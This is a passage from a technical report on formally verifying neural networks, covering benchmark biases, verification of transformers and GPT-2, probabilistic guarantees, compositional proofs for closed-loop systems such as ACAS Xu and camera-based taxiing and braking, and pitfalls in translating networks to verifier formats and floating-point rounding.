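The 94% can't be extended to other networks or to everything engineers might ask tools to verify, because the people who propose benchmarks choose cases that are informative about the tools. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, the proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. For the vision transformers, they removed both the easily verified images and those on which an attack succeeded. Such filtering makes the cases harder than average. Other choices make them easier, such as MetaRoom's camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

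Small networks also account for much of the total. The safeNLP benchmark supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 cases, nearly a third, and its networks have about 4,000 parameters. At least half of all cases involve networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters. SuperSimple, which never splits, settled 46% of the cases, mostly by finding counterexamples. It found only 27% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN.

At the other extreme, the networks with tens of millions of parameters tend to come with properties that let very little vary.

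| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528, some properties changing one pixel | 18 |
| cGAN, generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| TLL, synthetic networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |

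The first layer of VGG16, for example, has about 3.2 million neurons, each of which takes a three-by-three patch of pixels as input. If only one pixel can change, at most 576 of those neurons change, and the verifier can treat the rest as constants. The effect spreads in later layers, but the problem is still much smaller than the number of parameters suggests. The benchmark's properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, so "verified a network with 138 million parameters" can refer to problems of very different difficulty.

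What makes a network hard to verify is mainly the number of unstable neurons, those that some allowed inputs activate and others don't. The Relusplitter benchmark demonstrates this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is then always active and needs no split. But one can replace it with

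$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z) + 2,$$

which also equals $z$ and contains two unstable neurons.

The vision transformers in the table are much smaller and simpler than the ones engineers use. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one of the standard operations with a simpler one. The resulting networks classify about 60% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. The standard base vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many.

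### Proofs for image networks

A fairer test measures certified accuracy, the share of images in a whole test set that a tool can prove to be both correctly classified and robust. Konstantin Kaulen measured this for six convolutional networks, all trained to be easy to verify. He tested 10,000 images per network and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each image. TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs than CIFAR-10, in 200 categories.

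| Images and size of change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

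In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Because of the timeouts at 2/255, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the normal network's anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%, so either network could be the more robust one. A faster verifier would help a lot here.

At 8/255, the normal network's certified accuracy would rise only to 36.8% even if every unfinished case turned out to be robust. The verifier has already settled nearly every case, and in most cases where it found no proof, the network is wrong or not robust. The obstacle at this perturbation size is the conflict between accuracy and robustness. These networks are also small by current standards, and ordinary training gives well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

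### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to verify because of their attention layers. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens (words or parts of words) by multiplying numbers that each depend on the input, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Straight lines approximate products poorly, and a verifier that bounds each weight separately does not use the fact that the weights add up to 1. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, address the products with linear bounds that a program can adjust, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

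*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier can prove more when it uses the fact that token weights sum to 1. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so the verifier cannot prove that the first is always larger. But the third weight is at least 0.2, so the other two sum to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, which proves that the first is always larger.

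Zhang and colleagues used this idea, together with sets that represent products exactly, to analyse GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Earlier researchers had found two attention heads in its first layer that both seemed to detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested the heads on 60 sentences with small changes to the numbers that represent the words. At the smallest size of change, they could certify that one head kept attending most to the same token in all 60 sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one.

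They also report the first input-to-output analysis of the 124-million-parameter version, and they analysed one layer of a 355-million-parameter version. In the larger version, they certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in about 91%. Each input took around 45 minutes.

These results have two serious limits. First, they cover only tiny changes. In a smaller model, Zhang and colleagues used changes of only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the proofs don't cover replacing even one word. Second, beyond the first layer, the method relies on an error estimate from sampling, which the researchers double for safety when they analyse GPT-2 from end to end. They found no violation in 450 checks, but a doubled estimate is not a proven upper bound, so the end-to-end result is weaker than the proofs for ACAS Xu.

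In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They ask whether a simpler network, trained to imitate a layer and expose what it computes, still matches that layer when synonyms replace words. They could prove upper limits on the mismatch for every layer, but in later layers the limits were too large to be useful. Training the imitation with verification in mind reduced the limit by about 90% in the layer they tested.

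Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. No verifier, however powerful, could therefore prove that GPT-2 is robust to synonyms. Research on larger models continues, and in September 2026 the developers of NeuralSAT proposed ZonoGPT, an approach for large GPT models.

Longer texts also make the problem larger, because most verifiers for sequences treat each token as a further layer and so need more computation. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, look for cases where simple intervals work for texts of any length. They study networks that keep a running state, $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t$ comes from the latest token. If $a$ is 0.9 and each $u_t$ is uncertain by 0.1, the uncertainty in the state approaches $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ but never exceeds it,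 however long the text.

If the state has two parts and each step rotates it, interval bounds can become useless. In one example, the true state never deviates by more than about 5 times the size of the disturbance, but the interval bound grows by about 20% with every token and reaches about 200 million times the size of the disturbance after 100 tokens. Using disks instead of intervals avoids the problem, because a rotated disk is still a disk.

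Xie and Alanwar tested small two-layer networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary training, they could certify none of them against synonym substitutions. With special training, one type reached 84% accuracy, and for 72% of the reviews they proved that the answer stays correct however many copies of a given passage precede the review, even if synonyms replace words throughout. These networks are safe against very long texts partly because they lose information about earlier text. When about 4,000 neutral words followed a review, the networks retained no detectable trace of it.

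### Guarantees from samples

Some methods avoid the problem of size by running the network instead of analysing its structure, so they work for networks of any design. How long these methods take depends on how long the network takes to run once.

NNV uses one of them, conformal inference, on networks that are too large for its other methods. Kaulen and colleagues include a caveat from NNV's developers that this method provides only probabilistic guarantees. In the simplest form of conformal inference, a tool draws 999 random inputs from the region $X$, runs the network on each, and records the worst score. For any network, the probability that one more random input scores worse is at most 1 in 1,000.

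A guarantee based on random sampling applies to a random input rather than every input. If the network fails on one millionth of the region, 999 draws will miss the failures 99.9% of the time. The guarantee will be correct, but an attacker can still look for the failures. The guarantee also depends on how the tool draws the inputs, since inputs in actual use may concentrate in a part of the region that the random draws rarely reach.

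Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee for every small change, but for a different classifier. Instead of using the network's answer for an image, the new classifier adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer has a probability of at least $p > \tfrac12$, then this answer stays the same for all changes up to a Euclidean distance of

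$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the distance is about 0.58.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so users estimate it by sampling and accept a small chance, often 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. A car that makes ten decisions a second would need a million runs of the network per second to certify each decision this way. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. Because the distance is Euclidean, the certificate covers a change to every input at once only if the change is tiny, at most 0.0015 per input for an image with 150,528 inputs.

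For language models that choose their words at random, it may be natural to bound the probability of an unsafe output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) does this for rare unsafe outputs and points out that earlier methods gave only estimates, with no guarantee of accuracy. Such a bound helps answer questions like how often a model gives dangerous advice, but it is less reassuring when one failure is enough for a disaster and someone is trying to cause that failure.

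### Whether control needs large networks

These limits matter less if the networks that control dangerous machines can stay small, and there is some evidence that they can. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, those in the certificate benchmarks have at most 4,000, and those in the control loops that Sasaki and colleagues describe have at most a thousand neurons. A controller that receives a few physical quantities and returns a turn or a braking force often needs no more. On this view, engineers should keep the controller small and use large networks only for tasks where an error does no harm.

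However, researchers chose many of these examples because tools could handle them, so they don't show that small networks are good enough for a product. The argument also assumes that someone has already measured the physical quantities. A system that relies on cameras needs a network to extract those quantities from images, and such networks are larger. One aerospace benchmark in the secondary track of VNN-COMP has a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Robots that follow spoken instructions use even larger models.

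The LinearizeNN benchmark tries to make camera-based perception small enough to verify. It concerns an aircraft that uses a camera to stay on the centre line of a taxiway. A small network in front of the controller generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the surroundings. The combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, so a verifier can split their ranges as it does for ACAS Xu. The cGAN benchmark does something similar for images of a vehicle ahead, with networks of up to 68 million parameters. In both cases, the results apply to real perception only if the generated images resemble what a real camera would record in rain or at dusk.

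A monitor doesn't remove the problem either. The monitor for the car approaching the wall needs only distance and speed, but if the car has only a camera, a network has to estimate the distance from the image, and the car's safety depends on that network too.

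## Whether proofs about parts add up to a proof about the system

A camera-based car needs at least three parts to brake in time: a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle, a controller that chooses the braking force, and brakes that deliver it. Different teams often build and check these parts. Even if every team proves a property of its own part, the car may hit the obstacle, because no team has proved anything about the parts working together.

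### What a range leaves out

Splitting a proof between two teams can produce the same kind of overestimates that grew inside one tool for the system that halves its state at every step. The next state is $x' = x + u$, the controller outputs $u = -0.5x$, and $x$ starts between −1 and 1. One team verifies the controller and reports only that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. From this range, a second team can conclude only that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Neither team makes a mistake, but if they repeat this for five steps, they can prove only that the state is within about 7.6 of zero, when it is actually within about 0.03.

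The problem is that the first team's report left out how the command depends on the state. If the first team instead proves that $|u + 0.5x| \le 0.05$, which allows a small error in the command, the second team can conclude that $|x'| \le 0.5|x| + 0.05$, and the two proofs combine.

| Step | True limit | From the range of $u$ alone | From $\lvert u + 0.5x\rvert \le 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
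| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.13 |

### Right in 99.9% of frames

Probabilities can be just as hard to combine. Suppose a perception network is right in 99.9% of frames and processes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. It gets about 36 of those wrong. If one wrong frame is enough to cause a crash, the simplest bound on the hourly risk is the sum of the risks for each frame, $36{,}000 \times 0.001 = 36$. This bound is useless because every probability is at most 1. To bring it down to 0.001, the network would have to be wrong in fewer than 3 frames per 100 million.

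Most vehicles can survive a single wrong frame, so suppose instead that the car crashes only after ten wrong frames in a row. If the errors were independent, the risk would be less than 1 in $10^{25}$ per hour. But a network's errors tend to last, for example while the sun is low. If each hour's 36 errors all fall within the same 3.6 seconds, the car crashes every hour. The network is right in 99.9% of frames in both cases, so the car needs a guarantee about sequences, such as "never ten wrong frames in a row", which accuracy per frame doesn't provide.

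### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Bak and Tran found that an aircraft following the ACAS Xu networks' advice can still collide, a possibility that the open-loop proofs about those networks had not ruled out.

Their method works backwards from the collision, which they define as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divided all such situations into 1,267,200 small sets by relative position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude all along. For each set they repeated three steps:

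1. They computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn that the ownship was making.
2. They divided these earlier states into cells and ran the relevant networks once for each cell, to see whether any of them would have advised that turn.
3. They discarded the cells where none would have, and continued from the rest.

The search ends when no cells remain or when it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range. If it reaches such a state, it has found a complete path from an ordinary encounter to a collision.

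One run per cell is enough because Bak and Tran analysed a slightly altered system, which rounds the positions, speeds and headings before a network receives them. This rounding, which they call state quantization, makes the networks behave like a large lookup table, so the method works for networks of any size and design if they have few inputs. A collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks. If the original avoided the collision, they made the rounding finer and searched again.

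They began by rounding distances to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and angles to 1.5 degrees, and usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. They describe four collisions. In one, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path. In the third, the ownship is flying fast, at 964 feet per second.

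In the fourth, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. These are the same direction, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. It would be hard to find by examining only the network or only the aircraft, because it comes from how the angle is written as a number.

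Random simulation also finds some collisions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches produced none. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, the fastest ownship in any collision flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found.

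Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. This proof doesn't cover the original networks. They also checked for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds can cross the whole 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say their analysis could be extended to continuous time.

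The networks are an early prototype, and the study did not test the lookup table or any system in service. Some failures may be easy to repair, for example by giving the system a longer range. The study is therefore weak evidence about the safety of ACAS Xu as a product. But it is strong evidence about composition, because the collisions happened with perfect sensors, pilots who followed the system's advice, and networks that had passed most of their open-loop checks.

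### Contracts between parts

Proofs about parts do add up if each one supplies what the next one needs. Computer scientists have studied how to arrange this since the 1980s, under the name assume-guarantee reasoning. An assume-guarantee contract states that a component delivers a certain guarantee whenever its inputs meet a certain assumption. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ for the claim that any system containing the component $M$ and satisfying $A$ also satisfies $P$. The simplest proof rule is then

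$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true},\ M_1 \parallel M_2,\ P\rangle}.$$

If $M_1$ ensures $P$ under the assumption $A$, and $M_2$ ensures $A$ without any assumption, then the two together ensure $P$. For the halving system, $A$ could be the relation $|u + 0.5x| \le 0.05$. If $A$ were only the range of $u$, the second premise would still hold, but the first would fail for any useful $P$.

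Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, used such a contract to prove that a simulated car stays on a straight road in a changing cross-wind. The road extends 3 units to either side of its centre line. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network with more than 20,000 nodes receives the current reading $x$ and the previous reading $y$, and outputs a change $c$ in the car's sideways speed. Its contract is

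$$|x| \le 3.25 \ \text{ and }\ |y| \le 3.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |c(x, y) + 2x - y| < 1.25.$$

A short calculation shows why this is enough. If $p_t$ is the car's position at step $t$, its next position is

$$p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1} + c + (\text{change in wind}),$$

because the last movement, $p_t - p_{t-1}$, already includes the old speed and the old wind. According to the contract, $c$ is within 1.25 of $-2x + y$, and the readings $x$ and $y$ are within 0.25 of $p_t$ and $p_{t-1}$. The positions cancel and only the errors remain, which add up to less than

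$$2 \times 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.$$

So the car is still on the road. The argument works by induction over time. If the car has been on the road up to now, the contract applies now, so the car will be on the road at the next step. Without induction, the argument would be circular, because the contract assumes readings within 3.25, which holds only while the car is on the road.

The verifier Marabou checked the contract for the network, and the proof assistant Agda checked the argument about the car. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the task is easy and the network far larger than it needs to be, but the example is still useful because the Agda proof does not depend on the network's internals. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) generalises this division. One proof shows that the network meets a specification,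 and another shows that the system is safe with any function that meets it. After retraining the network, engineers would have to repeat only the first proof. Such methods are new, and in 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues still described programming-language support for verifying these combined systems as "nascent".

### Contracts inside one network

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule within a single network. It cuts the network into consecutive pieces and sets limits on the values that pass from one piece to the next. If the first piece guarantees these limits, and the second ensures the property whenever they hold, the property holds for the whole network.

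The difficulty is finding limits that are loose enough to prove for the first piece and tight enough to be useful for the second. Duong and colleagues show this with a small network cut in two, where the first piece passes two numbers, $n_1$ and $n_2$, to the second.

| How the tool chose the limits | $\lvert n_1\rvert$ at most | $\lvert n_2\rvert$ at most | First piece guarantees them | Enough for the second piece |
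|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick overestimate | 5 | 10 | yes | no |
| Values seen in samples | 2 | 4 | no | – |
| In between | 3 | 5 | not proved | – |
| Corrected after the failed proof | 4 | 7 | yes | yes |

The last row uses information from the failed attempt. When the verifier can't prove a limit, it still outputs how far it fell short, and the tool loosens the limit by that amount. The verifier has already proved this looser limit.

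Their tool, CoVeNN, uses an existing verifier to check each piece. They tested it on variational autoencoders and on residual networks (ResNets) that classify images, with 20 robustness properties per network. The table shows how many properties CoVeNN proved with NeuralSAT as its verifier, and how many two leading tools proved on the undivided network.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | CoVeNN | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
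|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 43,000 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 140 | | | 95 | 14 | 11 |

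The gain comes largely from using less memory. The tools ran on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes, which was too little for a tool to handle the larger networks whole. On the smallest ResNet, which fitted in memory, CoVeNN left the network undivided and proved no more than NeuralSAT did alone. Correcting the limits also matters, since Duong and colleagues proved only 45 properties without that step.

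CoVeNN saves memory but loses precision, because setting separate limits on each value discards the links between values, as the first team's report did in the halving example. The tool can therefore fail to prove true properties, and it never returns a counterexample. Neither CoVeNN nor the other tools reached an answer on 42 of the 140 properties.

### A contract for a camera

Contracts between parts of a network are comparatively easy because the parts exchange only lists of numbers, which a verifier can compute. Contracts are harder when the system includes a camera, because one side of the contract is then the physical world. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed contracts for such systems and identified choosing suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge.

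Much of the work since then uses TaxiNet, a perception network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller then steers based on these estimates.

Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a contract for TaxiNet without analysing the network. They modelled the controller and the aircraft with three ranges of position, three ranges of heading and three commands (left, right and straight on). The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. With perfect estimates, the model was safe. They then let the estimates take any value and computed the weakest assumption about them that keeps the aircraft safe. This assumption is no stricter than necessary, because any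 perception system that violates it would make the model unsafe.

If the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than 12 degrees further right, it must turn left immediately. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, so the contract allows all three, although only one is correct. The contract therefore requires much less than accuracy. The industrial partner uses such conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

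TaxiNet would still often break this contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured error rates on 11,108 images. In the situation just described, the rates in their published model imply that the estimate is exactly right about 31% of the time and acceptable about 74%. The coarse ranges probably make this look worse than it is, because an estimate a few centimetres over a boundary counts as wrong.

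Nobody can prove the second premise of the rule, that camera and network together satisfy the contract, because that would take a mathematical description of every image the camera might record. As with stop signs, nobody has one. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore turn the contract into a monitor that aborts the operation when the estimates violate it. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it checks a stricter version of the contract that refers only to the estimates. They confirm that the model with this monitor is safe, but the longer the aircraft taxis, the closer the probability of an abort gets to 1. A more accurate network only delays this. Aborting may be acceptable on a taxiway, where the aircraft can stop, but much less so during a landing.

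The abort probabilities also depend on an assumption about errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the taxiing system as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If estimates depend only on the aircraft's current position and heading, the model cannot represent a shadow that misleads the network for twenty frames in a row.

### Replacing the camera with a network

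The other approach is to model the camera with a second network. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on 10,000 simulated runway images for a small version of the taxiing problem, with images of 8 by 16 pixels. Joining the generator to the perception network reduces the inputs from 128 pixels to four, the same number as in the LinearizeNN benchmark.

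They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the smallest and largest possible steering angles in each. From these they computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

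This analysis loses information in the same way the two teams did. For each cell, it combines the largest heading error with the largest steering angle, even though the controller steers back when the heading error is large. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) avoided this in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* by adding the aircraft's motion to the network as another layer, so the verifier bounds the next state directly. They also joined several time steps into one large network. The computed region in which the aircraft finally settles was 175% larger with the earlier method than with theirs. For an emergency braking system with larger images, the earlier method couldn't prove any starting state safe.

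For years, according to Ladner and colleagues, the VNN-LIB benchmark format could not express properties that involve several networks or properties that use one network more than once. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express both.

The braking system has since become the main test. Its perception network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle, and a second network sets the brakes 20 times a second. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They search each cell for failures by simulation, then compute forwards from the start and, if necessary, backwards from the collision.

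| Images | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

This is clear progress. Two years earlier, more than a third of the greyscale cells were undecided, and nobody had reported results for the colour version at this control rate. Nearly all the unresolved colour cells are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed. Working backwards helped most, accounting for 3,774 of the greyscale proofs.

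For the colour version they also replaced the image generator with one that has 29,000 parameters instead of 3.9 million and reproduces unseen images more faithfully. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. The proof lets these conditions change at every step, although lighting usually stays much the same during one braking manoeuvre. The worst-case result still holds, because constant lighting is one of the sequences the proof covers.

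No formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera, and Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested it only on simulated images. To verify the colour system, they also replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a simpler one. In a comparison limited to about 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with the original. However, the simpler network is less accurate, with an average error of 38 centimetres in its distance estimates, compared with 17 for the original.

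## What it costs to put a network into a formal language

Akinwande and colleagues replaced the braking system's perception network because they could prove very little about the original. Nearly all projects change the network somewhat, though few change it that much. Most developers write and train networks in PyTorch, a Python library, and state requirements in units such as feet and degrees. Verifiers accept neither PyTorch code nor those units, so somebody has to translate the network and the requirement, and the proof then applies to the translation.

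### From PyTorch to a verifier

Suppose an engineer retrains one of the ACAS Xu networks in PyTorch and wants to prove property 3 again. The first trap lies outside the network. The published networks don't take distances in feet. Separate code subtracts an average from each input and divides the result by a range. For the distance, the average is 19,791.091 and the range is 60,261, so 1,500 feet becomes −0.3035 and 1,800 feet becomes −0.2986. The engineer has to convert every bound in the property in this way. For the heading and the scores, the VNN-LIB file then contains these lines:

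```
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380324))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

`X_2` is the intruder's heading divided by $2\pi$, and `Y_0` is the score for "clear of conflict". The last four lines state the opposite of the desired property because the file describes a counterexample, an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users have to negate the property by hand. An engineer who forgets to do this will probably notice, because the verifier will report a failure almost at once.

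A mistake in the conversion is harder to notice. If the retrained network uses an average of 20,791.091 and the engineer keeps the old average, the same bounds describe intruders 2,500 to 2,800 feet away. The verifier may well prove the property, but for the wrong distances. Rounding to nine decimals also changes the region slightly. The exact lower bound on the heading is 0.49338032358…, which the file rounds up, leaving out a range of headings about 3 billionths of a radian wide.

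Next, the engineer exports the network to ONNX. Some exporters run the program once on a sample input and record the operations. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) warns that such a trace can miss control flow because it contains only what happened in that run. Suppose the PyTorch code returns "clear of conflict" immediately if the intruder is more than 60,760 feet away, and runs the six layers otherwise. A trace made with a distant intruder would contain only the constant answer. A verifier could then instantly prove that the exported network never orders an unnecessary turn, but the proof would not cover the six layers missing from the export.

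ONNX also leaves room for interpretation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation gives no mathematical definition of convolution, only the statement that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Such details matter in average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. At the edge of an image, a patch may contain two pixels of brightness 1 and two zeros added as padding. By default, PyTorch counts the zeros and gets 0.5, while ONNX ignores them and gets 1. The exporter therefore has to set a flag, and a verifier that ignored the flag would analyse a different network.

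The verifier then converts the ONNX file into its own internal form, and the aircraft may run the network with yet another program. George and colleagues list other ordinary mistakes at these steps, such as a wrong attention mask or a network left in training mode. Engineers can run the original and the translation on many inputs and compare the outputs. This quickly exposes wrong padding, but it can miss an error in a branch that few inputs take.

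### Networks altered to fit the format

Some systems don't fit the format at all, so developers change them first. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe include several examples.

| Benchmark | Obstacle | What the developers did | Same function afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned index | one network chooses which other network to run | trained a single larger network | no |
| Vision transformers | layer normalisation | used batch normalisation | no |
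| Power grid | constraints with sines and cosines | added layers that compute the violations | yes, with extra outputs |
| LinearizeNN | the limit on the output depends on the input | added a connection that carries the input to the output | yes, with a different output |
| TLL | parallel paths that many tools can't read | stacked them into one network with mostly zero weights | yes |

The learned index predicts where a database stores a record. In the original design, a first network picks one of several second-stage networks to make the prediction. Verifiers had no convenient support for this selection step. The single network that replaced this design was trained separately, so a proof about its errors does not apply to the original.

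In the power-grid benchmark, the original network $N$ predicts generator settings from the demand $x$. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express the trigonometric functions in the laws of power flow, so the developers added a component $V$ that calculates how far the settings violate each constraint. The property is then simply

$$V(N(x)) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. The predictions stay the same, but most of the specification has moved into the network file. If $V$ contains a sine where a cosine should be, the verifier will check the wrong law. Someone reading the VNN-LIB file would see only a limit on a number.

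### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 1.0 was a small part of SMT-LIB, the standard language of SMT solvers. According to Ladner and colleagues, it had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. VNN-LIB 1.0 also could not describe a whole image at once. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, which few people would proofread.

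Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, strict types and non-linear operations, and it allows a property to involve several networks or several uses of one. The monotonicity property for bearings, for example, uses the network twice because it compares $f(x)$ with $f(x')$. Version 2.0 can express this directly, whereas under version 1.0 someone had to build a network file containing two copies of $f$ before a verifier could check the property.

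Benchmarks and tools adopted version 2.0 quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0, including two based on the ACAS Xu networks. Most tools could read most of the new files and fell back on the old version when a file contained something they didn't support. The organisers hope to use only version 2.0 next year.

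The new format makes the property more precise but leaves the network in ONNX. A working group is preparing a stricter ONNX profile for safety-related systems. Cordeiro and colleagues called this work "embryonic" in 2025.

### Rounding

A small network shows how far the exact arithmetic of most verifiers can differ from a computer's rounded arithmetic:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216, \qquad 0.5 \le x \le 1.$$

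In exact arithmetic, $y$ equals $x$, so a verifier can prove that $y \ge 0.5$. But just above 16,777,216 ($2^{24}$), the standard 32-bit floating-point format can store only every second whole number, so the computer rounds the sum back to 16,777,216 and outputs 0 for every $x$ in the range.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that such errors also undermine proofs about networks that nobody designed to exploit them. For trained image classifiers, they searched for images whose robustness a complete verifier could only just prove. Near the edge of the proven region, they found altered images that the actual program misclassified. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

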